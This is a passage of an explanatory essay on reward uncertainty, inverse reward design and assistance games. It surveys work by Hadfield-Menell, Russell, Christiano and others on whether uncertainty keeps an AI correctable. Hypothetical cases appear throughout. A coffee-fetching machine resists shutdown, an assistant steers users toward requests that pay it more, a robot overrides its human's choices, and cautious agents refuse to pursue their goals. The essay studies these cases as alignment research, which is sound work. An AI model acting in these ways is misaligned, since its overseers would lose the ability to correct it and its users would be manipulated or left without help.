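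A mistake in a fixed reward can't be corrected this way. In Bayesian terms, an agent with a fixed reward has a prior that gives one candidate a probability of 1 and all the others 0. Multiplying zero by 3 repeatedly still gives zero, so this agent could watch people object to its behaviour for ever without changing its goal. Even a careless prior that spreads some probability over many candidates is easier to correct, so the regress argument is wrong if it is taken to mean that nothing has improved.

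The reply holds only if the observations arrive in time. After two, the robot in the example still has odds of 111 to 1 against the truth, and it may already have done something irreversible. The original IRD agent gets only one observation, the proxy reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important, partly because a cautious robot that can't ask will avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as it avoids lava.

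### Why a learning rule may be easier to write

Proponents can also argue that a rule for learning values might be far shorter than a description of the values. The Minecraft assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues is a small-scale example. Describing a house means specifying what belongs in each of 1,100 cells, and a different house needs a new description. But the procedure for working out what someone is building stays the same for every house, however elaborate the plans.

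Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known sceptics of the idea that uncertainty will keep an agent correctable, grants this point. He thinks it plausible that some program for working out human values from all the available evidence is much shorter than any program that states them outright. If people had such a program, he writes, they could give it to a machine, let the machine improve itself at any speed, and expect it to end up with the right values. But he added in 2017 that every formal proposal for one had failed almost immediately.

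A short rule can still be very hard to find, because vast numbers of short programs exist and most would learn something other than human values. Designers would lack the correct answers that the Minecraft researchers had, so they would have to judge a candidate rule partly by whether its conclusions seemed right to them. Their judgement would be least reliable in the unfamiliar situations where they most needed the agent's help. Yudkowsky's concession therefore weakens the claim that writing a learning rule must be as hard as writing the reward, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to write such a rule.

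### Errors that data cannot correct

The wash-out calculation depends on conditions that can fail in each part of the inference. One is that the true reward lies within the support of the prior. Discussing this condition with Filan on AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said that choosing a good prior partly means choosing the right features. For a product with many users, he would fit the prior to data, but to analyse worst cases he would use as broad a set of rewards as possible.

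A close approximation to the true reward may be enough in practice, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask for no more than that. How close it must be depends on how capable the agent is. A less capable robot may behave well with a reward that ignores a minor feature, while a much more capable one may find a plan that sacrifices that feature completely.

The calculation also requires that the observations, as the robot interprets them, favour the truth. Suppose that Alice hates lava but consistently overlooks it, so that she leaves it out of every reward she writes, even for maps where lava is in plain view. A robot that treats her errors as independent will count each omission as fresh evidence that she doesn't mind lava. More data will then make the robot more confident in the wrong conclusion, even if its prior strongly favoured the truth. If each omission favours the wrong conclusion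 by 3 to 1, a robot that begins with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the truth will have odds of about 2 to 1 against it after seven rewards, and nearly 4,800 to 1 against it after fourteen.

Finally, the observations have to distinguish between the candidates. If two rewards make everything the robot will ever see equally probable, each observation multiplies the odds by 1, so prior odds of 1,000 to 1 never change. For example, if lava never appears in training, the robot can't use its training observations to distinguish between rewards that differ only in how they value lava. It also can't tell whether a person likes something or is making a predictable mistake if she would act the same way in both cases.

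The regress argument holds when the prior gives the correct goal a probability of zero, when two goals predict the same evidence, or when the agent can't revise a wrong model of its designers. Greater intelligence can't fix the first two errors, and with the third it lets the agent reach the wrong conclusion faster. But the argument doesn't hold for every input that people wrote. If a badly chosen prior still gives the correct goal some probability, an agent with plenty of informative evidence can recover from it, and a more intelligent agent finds that evidence sooner.

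## Situations the designer never imagined

Plenty of evidence can correct a badly chosen prior, but Alice's proxy contains no evidence about lava. The agent's posterior about lava is therefore prior-dominated, meaning that evidence has barely changed it and the prior determines what the agent does. Sceptics expect a superhuman agent to have many such posteriors, because it will be able to do many things that nobody has tested.

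### Why the lava weight drops out

To see exactly what Alice's robot can learn, split the list of weights w into two parts. Let u be the weights on familiar features, such as grass and dirt, and let ℓ be the weight on lava. Let F(v) be the average totals of the familiar features when the robot follows the proxy v in training, and let L(v) be the average number of lava cells it crosses. The value of that behaviour under a candidate reward is then

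w·φ(v) = u·F(v) + ℓ × L(v)

On a map without lava, L(v) is zero for every proxy Alice could have written, so the lava term drops out of both the likelihood and the normalising constant. This leaves

P(u, ℓ | v) ∝ P(u, ℓ) × exp(β × u·F(v)) / Z(u)

The lava weight now appears only in the prior, P(u, ℓ). If the prior treats lava as independent of everything else, P(u, ℓ) equals P(u) × P(ℓ), and summing over all values of u gives

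P(ℓ | v) = P(ℓ)

Reading Alice's reward leaves the robot's beliefs about lava unchanged. A higher β makes no difference, because β multiplies a total of zero.

A correlated prior, in which the lava weight depends on the other weights, lets the robot learn something indirectly. The formula becomes

P(ℓ | v) = Σ P(ℓ | u) × P(u | v)

where the sum runs over all values of u. Suppose the people who set up the robot think that a designer who minds grass has a 90% chance of minding lava, and that one who cares only about speed has a 30% chance. With even odds on grass, the robot starts with a 60% probability that Alice minds lava. In the earlier example, her proxy raised the probability that she minds grass from 50% to about 77%. The probability that she minds lava then rises to about 76%.

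The robot has learned something about lava from Alice's reward, but only through the 90% and the 30% in its prior. No reward written for a lava-free map can change those two numbers. Even if the robot became certain that Alice minds grass, its probability that she minds lava would rise no higher than 90%.

The robot can also depend on its prior for features that were present in training, as with the two matching sensors in the lava experiment. If their weights for a target are a and b, each target adds a + b to the score. Alice's proxy might show that a + b is about 20, but weights of 20 and 0, 10 and 10, or 120 and −100 all fit this equally well, so the robot has only its prior to choose between them.

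### One lava cell or ten dirt cells

Suppose the robot can reach the target by two routes. One crosses four dirt cells and one lava cell, and the other crosses ten dirt cells. The robot knows that it loses 1 point for each dirt cell it crosses. Its prior for the lava weight is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of s, so a larger s makes it more plausible that lava is very good or very bad.

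A robot that maximises its average reward assigns the lava cell a reward of 0. It scores the lava route at −4 and the dirt route at −10, so it crosses the lava whatever the value of s. Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that this is reasonable if the aim is to do well on average. For all the robot knows, the strange terrain could be a magic carpet that carries it straight to its destination.

A risk-averse robot like those used in IRD samples possible rewards from its posterior and picks the route with the best worst-case score. If it draws 50 lava weights from the bell curve, the lowest will average about 2.25 standard deviations below the mean. The worst score for the lava route is then about −4 − 2.25s.

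| s | Worst score, lava route | Score, dirt route | Cautious robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.25 | −10 | Cross the lava |
| 2 | −8.5 | −10 | Cross the lava |
| 3 | −10.75 | −10 | Take the detour |
| 10 | −26.5 | −10 | Take the detour |

The robot stops crossing when s exceeds about 2.7, where 2.25s equals the 6 points that the short cut saves. No data help determine s. The robot's choice also depends on the number of samples. With 10 samples instead of 50, the lowest weight is only about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the robot with s = 3 crosses.

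### Familiar features at unfamiliar levels

A robot's evidence can also fail to cover a situation that contains nothing new. Suppose Alice builds a gardening robot and gives it 0.1 points for every litre of water it puts on a vegetable bed each day. She tests it with amounts between 0 and 10 litres, and the vegetables do well. Later the robot gains access to a fire hydrant and could deliver 10,000 litres. It would earn 1,000 points for doing so, although watering never earned more than 1 point in testing.

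Other reward functions fit her tests almost equally well.

| Reward for x litres | At 10 litres | At 10,000 litres |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1x | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.1x up to 10 litres, then no more | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1x − 0.0001x² | 0.99 | −9,000 |

These functions differ by at most a hundredth of a point between 0 and 10 litres, but at 10,000 litres one gives the flood a very high score and another gives it a very low score.

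In one respect this is worse than the lava case, where a robot with a wide prior at least has a posterior that reflects its ignorance. If the gardening robot's reward space contains only multiples of x, it may conclude that the weight is between 0.09 and 0.11 and so be confident that the flood is worth between 900 and 1,100 points. Mindermann and colleagues saw such false certainty in simulations where the true reward included squares and products of features. An agent that assumed a plain weighted sum became very sure of its conclusions and performed badly in new environments.

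A more flexible reward function, such as a neural network, doesn't necessarily help. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to unfamiliar objects, gives the example of a reward learned from demonstrations with a paintbrush. Whatever its mathematical form, this reward may give arbitrary values to situations that contain modelling clay, even if the clay plays the same part in the task as the paintbrush.

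### Why capability makes the gap wider

A robot that can only roll around Alice's garden seldom encounters situations she hasn't tested. If it could divert rivers, it could create situations that have never existed, but her proxy reward would still be evidence only about what she wants in the garden.

Optimisation pushes the robot towards untested options. If the weight on water is positive, more water always scores higher, so the best-scoring plan is at the limit of what the robot can do. When that limit rises from 10 litres to 10,000, the robot's preferred plan moves to 10,000 as well.

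A superhuman agent could learn a lot about lava and floods by itself, but it might lack a different kind of information. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell distinguishes "objective information", which concerns how the world will unfold, from "normative information", which concerns how to value the possible outcomes. An agent gets better at gathering objective information through instruments and experiments as it becomes more capable, but normative information ultimately has to come from people.

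Hadfield-Menell thinks that people can supply only a limited amount of information about what they want. They can consider only so many possibilities, and he says he can't imagine truly strange situations without experiencing them, thinking hard about them or finding an analogy. Working out what one wants also takes effort, so even the best solution to an assistance game may leave some of a person's goals unknown because finding them isn't worth the trouble. He suspects that this imbalance between the two kinds of information is behind much of the concern about existential risk.

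Better factual knowledge solves part of the lava problem. If lava destroys the robot, the robot never reaches the target, which is already a failure under Alice's existing reward, so the robot only needs to know the physics to avoid the lava. Filan raised this point in the interview and offered a harder case, in which the robot crosses the lava unharmed but comes out hot enough to burn anyone who touches it. A superhuman robot could predict the burns precisely, but how much they matter depends on a weight that Alice's tests never involved.

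Hadfield-Menell concludes that an agent should restrain itself according to how much it knows about people's goals, for instance by limiting how quickly it changes the world. His colleagues and others have tried several ways to build in such restraint.

### Planning for the worst

Risk-averse planning helped Alice's simulated robot avoid lava, but it would also make a robot avoid a pot of gold. It also depends on a reference point that the designers choose.

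Hadfield-Menell's first attempt at risk-averse planning failed completely because the sampled rewards had no common reference point. The evidence can't determine what constant is added to all of a reward's scores, and his inference program had given each sampled reward an arbitrary one. These constants influenced which reward counted as the worst more than the real differences in value did. He solved the problem by choosing a reference point to which every reward had to assign the same score.

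This choice also determines what the robot falls back on when it is very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried reference points including the starting position, which makes a very uncertain robot try to stay where it is, and the training average, which makes it try to reproduce its behaviour from training. The robot can't work out the right fallback from its evidence, because it needs one when that evidence runs out, so "you have to say what to do in that case", as Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP.

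For a superhuman agent, neither stopping nor repeating its training behaviour is clearly safe. If the agent is running a power grid, stopping could cause a disaster. The agent may also be unable to repeat its training behaviour if the world no longer resembles the training environment.

Designers also have to decide whether the robot looks for the worst reward over a whole route or separately at each step. Suppose one plausible reward gives lava −10 and marsh +10, and another gives the opposite. A route with one cell of each totals 0 under both rewards. A robot that assumes the worst at each step scores the route at −20, a total that neither reward gives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still found the step-by-step version much more robust. They suspect the reason is that their program works with a limited sample of rewards, which is likely to contain a low weight for each terrain somewhere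 but may not contain a single reward that is low for all of them.

With a good prior, an agent can be cautious and lose very little reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 small grids where the demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells. Both the true rewards and the prior followed a bell curve. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best behaviour scores 100, an agent that maximised its average reward scored about 75. An agent that planned for the worst 10% of cases did equally well, as long as both agents used a very accurate posterior.

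However, the cautious agent would have rated the best behaviour very poorly. Judged by the worst 10% of cases, that behaviour scored about −4, while the agent's own plan scored 62. The best routes went through cells the demonstrations had never reached, and the posterior gave some probability to those cells being harmful.

A harsher form of caution can leave an agent almost useless. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes an agent that divides the estimated value of each action by a number that grows with uncertainty. The agent measures uncertainty by the disagreement among five value estimates and among three simulated human raters. In a test on a 10 by 10 grid with three tempting traps, a standard learning agent entered the traps about 4,290 times in its last 100 episodes. The discounting agent entered them 274 times, a reduction of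 93.6%.

The cautious agent's average reward also fell, from about 166 to 1.2. Singha considers this intentional, since the standard agent earned its high score from the traps. But the real goal was worth 10 points, so an average of 1.2 suggests that the cautious agent rarely reached the goal either.

The method also assumes that high uncertainty marks the places where the reward is wrong. In the watering example, five estimates trained on the same weighted sum could all give 10,000 litres a very high reward.

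Dividing by uncertainty also has a hidden reference point, because it moves every score towards zero. This makes a good but uncertain option less attractive, as intended, but a bad one more attractive. All the scores in the lava example are negative, so if the uncertainty about lava doubled the divisor, the lava route's score would rise from −4 to −2 and the robot would be more inclined to cross. Singha's proof that uncertainty always lowers a score applies only to positive values.

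In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), simulated robots that penalised uncertainty heavily stayed close to their starting point instead of pursuing their goal. Liampas calls the general problem "blindness to success" and warns that, in a more extreme case, a robot could prefer a harmful action to a beneficial one because it is completely certain of the harmful one's value.

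Capability does give a cautious agent one advantage, because a better planner can find more ways of doing a job with familiar means, such as a dirt route that a weaker robot would have missed. This works well for jobs that people already know how to do. But the main reason to build a superhuman agent is to do things nobody has managed before, and an agent that stays within the tested range will do few of them.

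### Expecting more harm than good

Designers could instead keep average-case planning and change the prior. Suppose the robot's prior gives lava a 95% chance of having a weight of 0 and a 5% chance of −200. The average weight is −10, so the lava route scores −14, and the robot takes the ten-cell detour without any special rule for caution. It also needs no reference point, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change which route has the best average. The robot can still accept a risk that seems worthwhile, and would cross the lava if the detour were 20 cells long.

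Discussing this option on AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said that his team had used a bell curve out of laziness, and that a prior with heavier tails (more probability on extreme values) would suit catastrophic failures better. Filan pointed out that heavy tails wouldn't be enough if they were symmetrical. A 5% chance of −200 and a 5% chance of +200 average out to 0, so the robot crosses. Hadfield-Menell agreed that only the harmful side should have the heavy tail. He conceded that this starts to look like adjusting the mathematics to get the behaviour one wants, and that modifying the objective directly might be easier.

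There is a principled reason to expect large, unplanned changes to do more harm than good. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare two values of the future, both measured by human preferences. The baseline value is what the future is worth if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is what it would be worth if events followed a very simple random pattern unrelated to those preferences.

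They argue that the orthogonal value is typically far lower. People have long been improving their surroundings, and they have also evolved to suit their environment, for example to breathe the oxygen in the air. A future that takes no account of what people want would lose most of these benefits.

Marklund and colleagues use the two values to define catastrophe. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves the world slightly below the baseline. An agent that brings the world close to the orthogonal value has undone most of what made the world good for people. This definition could also serve as a rule for planning, though they don't propose it as one. The world without the agent is a less arbitrary reference point than the starting position, and a superhuman agent should be good at predicting what would happen without it.

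The argument is much weaker for small changes. A random rearrangement of the whole world would almost certainly be worse for people, but it doesn't follow that a new type of terrain is more likely to be bad than good. The probability of a very harmful outcome is also still a guess. In the example, the robot switches when the probability of −200 passes 3%, and Alice's tests provide no evidence about that probability.

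A pessimistic prior can also stop an agent from acting at all. If each unfamiliar feature lowers a plan's expected reward by 10, a plan that involves 30 of them loses 300. In a truly new environment, almost any plan would look worse than doing nothing.

### Asking the designer

A robot that doesn't know whether Alice minds lava could ask her. Suppose she answers truthfully and the robot then takes the better route. With s at 10, its average score would be about −2.3, compared with −4 if it crossed without asking. The answer is worth 1.7 points, so the robot should ask if asking lowers its score by less than that. With s at 1, the lava penalty is almost certainly smaller than the 6 points the short cut saves, so the answer is worth practically nothing. The robot's reason for asking therefore depends on s, the same unmeasured number that its reason for caution depends on.

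Mindermann and colleagues built active inverse reward design, a version of IRD that queries the designer. Each query shows her a small set of reward functions, and she picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment. The program chooses the set for which her answer should be most informative. It estimates this by measuring how unpredictable her answer is, then subtracting the unpredictability that would remain if her true reward were known. Without the subtraction, the program might waste queries on options she likes equally, where her answer would be random.

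Choosing from a small set of rewards can reveal more about the designer's preferences than ordinary IRD, in which she picks one reward from all the possibilities and so reveals only which behaviour she considers best. In the flight example, the program could not learn that she dislikes flying overnight, because this did not affect her favourite flight. Active IRD offers her just two rewards, one that picks an $8 daytime flight and one that picks a $6 overnight flight. She wants neither flight, but she prefers the first, so the program learns that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight.

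In simulations with 20 features, small sets chosen at random took about five questions to produce better decisions in new environments than ordinary IRD. Choosing the most informative sets improved the results further. The method could also infer a complicated true reward, with hundreds of interactions between features, while asking only about simple weighted sums. However, a program supplied all the answers, and Mindermann and colleagues had not yet tested the method on people.

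Active IRD worked for overnight flights because they were available in training, but it can't work for lava if the training garden has none, however many questions the robot asks. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest actively choosing the training environments as well.

Liampas has the robot store the environments it meets in use and ask its questions about those. In a test, Liampas introduced new features in stages, so that each batch of environments contained some that were absent from earlier ones. The program reached nearly optimal behaviour after about 40 answers, compared with 10 to 30 when all the features were present from the start. The method overcomes the mathematical obstacle because lava does appear in the environments the robot asks about. But the robot has to meet the lava before it can ask, so it relies on risk-averse planning to get through the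 first encounter safely.

A robot also needs an accurate estimate of its own uncertainty to choose good questions. Bajgar and colleagues compared their method with an older, overconfident one, whose 90% ranges contained the true reward only 52% of the time. When the two methods chose which demonstrations to request from an expert, the older one stopped improving after about ten requests, while the new one nearly matched an exact calculation that needed far more computation.

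### Questions that people cannot answer

All of these results assume that somebody knows the true reward. Liampas points out that a real person, unlike the simulated one, doesn't know it and would struggle to judge a reward function from its weights. Seeing the behaviour that each reward function produces would make this easier, but Alice would still find it much harder to recognise a bad plan for redesigning an economy than a bad route across a lawn.

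A superhuman agent might help by turning questions about unfamiliar actions into questions about familiar outcomes. For example, it could work out that a particular change to the atmosphere would give more children asthma, then ask Alice about that instead of the atmospheric change. This uses the factual knowledge in which the agent excels, but it fails when the outcomes are unfamiliar too. If a plan would create new kinds of minds, people may have no settled view for the agent to discover, however clearly it explains the facts.

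The agent could also ask people what to do, without asking what anything is worth. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, including Russell, prove in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) that this can work even when some mistakes are permanent. They start with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing in its experience indicates which is which, and it can't try one and then go back. However intelligent the agent is, it can only guess unless a mentor who knows the answer helps it.

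Their agent asks the mentor for an action whenever its state isn't similar enough to those it has seen before. Otherwise it relies on what it has learned. As the run gets longer, the average difference between its reward and the mentor's approaches zero, and so does the fraction of steps on which it asks for help. The agent needs no prior over rewards, so the problem no longer involves the number s.

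But it does need a measure of similarity. If this measure rates lava as similar to orange clay, the agent won't ask before driving into it. The guarantee also weakens rapidly as the measure includes more properties, or dimensions. Ignoring constant factors, the bound on the average shortfall takes about 10,000 steps to drop to a tenth of its initial size with one dimension, and about 10^22 steps with ten.

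The standard of success matters even more for a superhuman agent. The theorem compares the agent with its mentor, who doesn't have to be perfect. If she knows that lava is dangerous, the agent learns to avoid it. But if she gives disastrous advice in a situation unlike any she has encountered, an agent that follows her advice still meets the standard.

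## Views that give reward inference a smaller role

An agent that follows a mentor can do no better than her judgement allows, and one that relies on a written prior depends on what its designers could foresee. Some researchers accept limits like these and look for a smaller task that reward inference can do well. Others also want agents to learn what people want but doubt that a reward function can describe it.

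### A prior that is good enough for now

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes machines that respond to human values "whatever they are". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reports that Russell took a more modest position in a conversation with him. According to Christiano, Russell accepts that inferring human goals may remain hard even with unlimited data, but thinks cognitive science might keep pace with AI, so that the best prior available at each stage would be good enough for the machines built then.

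These positions are compatible, since Russell makes his stronger claim about assistance games only "in principle". An engineer without the ideal prior can still ask whether her current prior is good enough for the machine she is about to switch on.

How long this approach works depends on how fast the robot's capacity grows and how fast scientists learn what people want from it. Suppose that scientists understand what people want from the gardening robot up to 40 litres of water, and that they extend this by 20 litres a year. The robot can deliver 10 litres, and its capacity doubles every year. After three years it can deliver 80 litres and the scientists' understanding reaches 100, but a year later it can deliver 160 and their understanding reaches only 120. Starting with another 100 litres of understanding would give the scientists just one more year. If their understanding also doubled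 every year, the robot would never overtake it.

Christiano finds Russell's position mostly plausible as a brief stopgap, or if AI systems do most of the cognitive science. Ivan Vendrov values even a brief stopgap, because better value learning lets people safely deploy more capable systems and buys them time. He thinks it might prove decisive when combined with other work, such as automating alignment research.

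One participant in their discussion asked why anyone would put such a prior into a superintelligent agent when designers could first update it on the available evidence and inspect the result. Doing so would also avoid the mistakes an agent makes early on. Another participant agreed that designers should do this, but thought they should still leave the agent some uncertainty because they probably couldn't update the prior completely.

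Christiano thinks an AI is very unlikely to kill everyone out of uncertainty about what people want, because people obviously want to stay alive. If the main danger is a machine that understands what people want but pursues something else, a better prior over human preferences does little to reduce that danger.

Those who see reward inference as a stopgap agree with sceptics that today's priors would not be safe in a machine of unlimited ability, but they share proponents' view that a prior can be worth improving even if it will eventually fail. Their approach also requires somebody to notice when the prior is no longer good enough and hold back the next machine.

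### A tool for studying the problem

Hadfield-Menell valued assistance games mainly as a tool for analysis because he doubted that the inference methods of 2021 were good enough for a truly advanced system. He concluded that researchers should put a lot of effort into estimating uncertainty, especially about what people value.

The analysis compares pairs of strategies, one for how the human expresses her goal and one for how the robot interprets it. Researchers can calculate how well each pair does and how badly it fails when the human makes a mistake. If even the best pair leaves the robot ignorant of part of the goal, they know the robot needs more interaction or information before anyone deploys it. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell describes even ordinary supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples people have labelled, as a language for specifying goals. Researchers can therefore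 study it the same way.

Researchers can also change the game's assumptions and study the results. The basic game assumes that the human knows her own reward, but Hadfield-Menell and Chan studied a version in which she has to discover it by trying things. Hadfield-Menell's example is a visitor from outer space who has never had tea or coffee. A robot that took her first choice as her settled preference might keep serving her the wrong drink. A better robot lets her try both and may help her find out which she likes.

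Existing products have similar problems. In Hadfield-Menell's example, Facebook measures how much people engage with the site but not how much they regret it. Companies are slow to discover such gaps and add new measurements. An assistance game makes this correction part of what researchers study, instead of something engineers do afterwards. Shallow Review's overview of the field, *Assistance games, assistive agents*, describes a similar strategy of finding out what can go wrong when people take part in training a model, then building tools that help it learn what they want.

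Vendrov also considers the game a formal statement of the alignment problem, and has found such a statement helpful when talking to AI researchers. The regress argument is much less damaging to a problem statement than to a solution. If nobody can write the required prior, a good statement of the problem should make that clear.

Hadfield-Menell concedes to the sceptics that the results suggest it is probably a mistake to build systems whose behaviour approaches that of a fully rational agent. He expects safe systems to devote at least as much of their design to managing goals as to achieving them. On this view, proponents can keep their mathematics but can no longer treat it as a design for the systems themselves.

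### Learning only what a task requires

An agent with a smaller job may need to know much less about what people want. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games cover both specific tasks, such as designing a good computer processor, and learning everything a person cares about. For the narrow case, he would give the robot mainly circuit-design actions and a prior that concentrates on features relevant to processors, perhaps ten measures of performance. The robot would then learn about processors without needing a rule to ignore everything else.

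Information is useful to the robot only if it can change what the robot does. Suppose the robot can design either an efficient chip, which is worth 6 to the customer, or a fast one, which is equally likely to be worth 10 or 4 depending on her needs. Without asking, it builds the fast chip and earns 7 on average. If it asks about her needs first, it can build whichever chip is better for her and earn 8 on average, so the question is worth 1 point. A question about her religious beliefs is worth nothing, because no answer would change which chip the robot builds.

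Hadfield-Menell warns that a task can be less narrow than it looks. People use some processors to mine cryptocurrency, for example, so a good design might have to account for environmental effects.

In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano describes two extremes. An ambitious learner works out what a person wants in the very long run. It could keep pursuing her goals if she died tomorrow, or rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want if humanity disappeared. A narrow learner works out the smaller goals she is pursuing now, such as scheduling an appointment.

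The ambitious learner has to settle questions on which people are uncertain or inconsistent, such as how to balance their own welfare against that of others. Christiano doubts that a person wants any single thing in many of these cases. The narrow learner can avoid such questions. But people will eventually want machines to make long-term plans much better than their own, and it isn't clear that narrow learning can provide these safely.

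Christiano thinks narrow learning could still go further than it first appears. People have some clear goals that serve many purposes, such as acquiring resources, understanding the world and staying in control of their machines. An agent could pursue these with all its ingenuity and leave people to decide how to use the results. It could also help them deliberate by removing errors that interfere with their aims. It would need a robust understanding of "meaningful control", but it wouldn't have to solve population ethics.

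A powerful agent can be dangerous even when its goal is narrow. In Russell's example, a machine told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) therefore want to limit the machine as well as the goal. They consider learned rewards reasonable for bounded systems in settings where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Someone buying groceries, for example, can usually decide how much extra to pay for quality. A badly learned reward could still do harm in such a setting, but the system would not reliably cause unintended effects elsewhere.

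Combining many narrow goals in one assistant creates a new problem, because the assistant may try to influence which requests it receives. Suppose it typically earns 9 points for telling a joke and 3 for checking a tax return. If it maximises its total over all requests, it gains 6 points whenever it persuades a user to ask for a joke instead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the assistant no preference between different sequences of requests, so that it does its best on each one without trying to influence which ones it gets. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to build this at scale, and that uncertainty about the reward might also prevent the bad incentive.

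People who hold the narrow view agree with proponents that reward inference works for a class of jobs, but they also agree with sceptics that success at those jobs is no evidence that it would work for an agent acting freely in the world.

### Values that one number can't express

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that reward functions describe even one person's values poorly. One of their objections is that a reward function scores each step using only the current state and action, then adds up the scores. Whether someone breaks a promise depends on what she said earlier, so the function can penalise a broken promise only if the state includes a record of her promises.

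Designers could score whole histories instead, but then the agent could learn very little from the evidence. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, her behaviour is consistent with preferring apples, but also with valuing only that exact sequence of purchases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend formats between these extremes, such as reward machines, which give a reward function a limited memory of past events.

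They also argue that people can't always place their options on a single scale. For example, someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may think neither option is better without thinking they are equally good.

Suppose somebody offers her an extra €100 to move. If moving and staying had been exactly equal to her, she would now prefer to move. If she is still undecided, no single number for each option can represent her view. Moving with the money is better than moving without it, so they can't both have the same score as staying.

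Even a clear preference leaves out the reasons behind it. Suppose Alice prefers her robot to drive on dirt instead of grass. She may want to protect the lawn, or she may dislike cleaning grass cuttings off the robot. The two reasons lead to different conclusions about whether the robot should avoid a flower bed, which it could damage without getting dirty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three stages. A person first judges her options by separate standards, such as honesty or health. She then combines these judgements as far as she can, which may leave some options unranked, and finally chooses.

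A proponent of Bayesian inference can accept this model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves suggest that an AI system could infer the three stages by extending existing Bayesian methods, and that language models could supply approximate meanings for words such as "helpful". The agent's hypotheses would be more complex than a list of weights, but it would still revise their probabilities as it observed people.

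"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" concludes that a general assistant should meet standards appropriate to its role, negotiated by the people affected, instead of maximising anyone's preferences. This is harder to reconcile with Russell's principles than the paper's earlier conclusions. An agent could try to infer the standards too, but its designers would have to decide whose judgements counted as evidence.

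### How forced choices mislead a robot

A robot may also be less willing to defer to people if it ignores the fact that they can't compare some options. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) analyse a person who judges options by two separate scores, or utilities. If she has to choose between options she can't compare, she combines the scores using weights that vary from choice to choice.

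For example, suppose option A scores 8 for cost and 2 for fairness, while option B scores 3 and 6. If she gives cost a weight of w and fairness a weight of 1 − w, A is worth 2 + 6w and B is worth 6 − 3w. She picks A when w is above about 0.44. If w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, she picks B about 22% of the time.

A robot that assumes a person has one fixed utility may settle on the average weight of 0.5, which makes A worth 5 and B worth 4.5. Her choices of B then look like mistakes to the robot. If it is certain of these values and expects her to choose A 78% of the time and B 22% of the time, it expects about 4.9 from letting her decide and 5 from choosing A itself. It therefore bypasses her, even though she has made no mistake.

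Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say they can't compare two options, and having the robot learn several utilities at once. Under one rule they consider, an option counts as better only if it does better on every utility. They prove that, under this rule, no other choice is better than deferring to a rational human.

This is weaker than the original off-switch result, in which an uncertain robot strictly prefers to wait for a human who judges correctly. In the example, A is better on cost and B on fairness, so the robot no longer has a reason to bypass the human, but it has no reason to wait for her either. It needs another rule for such cases.

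The proposal keeps Bayesian inference. In one demonstration, Benavoli and colleagues gave a program 100 choices by a simulated person with two hidden utilities. The program recovered both, apart from changes of scale that would not affect the person's choices. However, the researchers had specified the number of utilities.

They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the human had a single utility and sometimes chose wrongly. A robot that used only its best estimate of her utility never deferred to her. Three robots that approximated the posterior in different ways sometimes deferred, and they made similar decisions. The two sets of results support both the sceptics' criticism of a single reward function and the proponents' claim that an agent should represent its uncertainty.

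### Values whose meaning changes

Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that any fixed description of values becomes less adequate as an AI system becomes more capable. The argument combines three problems. Facts about what people do don't establish what anyone ought to do. Important values, such as liberty and equality, may have no common measure. And a capable system changes the world in ways that alter what people's concepts mean.

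Spizzirri thinks that when designers try to solve one of the three problems separately, the other two interfere. More data about people's choices will still contain their conflicting values. An agent can keep several goals instead of combining them, but data about behaviour can't show how much each one should count. Even if the designers chose the right balance, the meaning of the goals might later change.

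Spizzirri's example of the last problem is an assistant that must obtain users' consent. During training, consent means explicit approval. Later, the assistant develops an emotional rapport with its users, who begin to approve things they would otherwise have refused. Their approval is still explicit, but it is no longer free. Similarly, the two sensors in the lava experiment matched until the test map, where their readings differed. The robot could respond cautiously because it had both readings, but nobody building the assistant had thought to distinguish explicit approval from free approval.

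Spizzirri credits assistance games with representing uncertainty, but points out that the machine is uncertain only about which utility function a person has, not about whether she has one. Learning several utilities, as Benavoli and colleagues propose, partly answers this objection. A proponent could also add hypotheses in which preferences change, or even use a prior over every goal that a computer program can express. Vendrov notes that such a prior is easy to describe in the abstract, though reasoning with it could be impossibly difficult.

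However many reward hypotheses an agent considers, it still needs to connect them to behaviour. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that the reward parameter θ could represent a person's welfare in the sense used by moral philosophers. It might then stay constant, but its connection to her behaviour could be extremely complicated, and she might not know it herself. If θ instead represents how she feels from day to day, her behaviour is a better guide to it, but θ changes over time.

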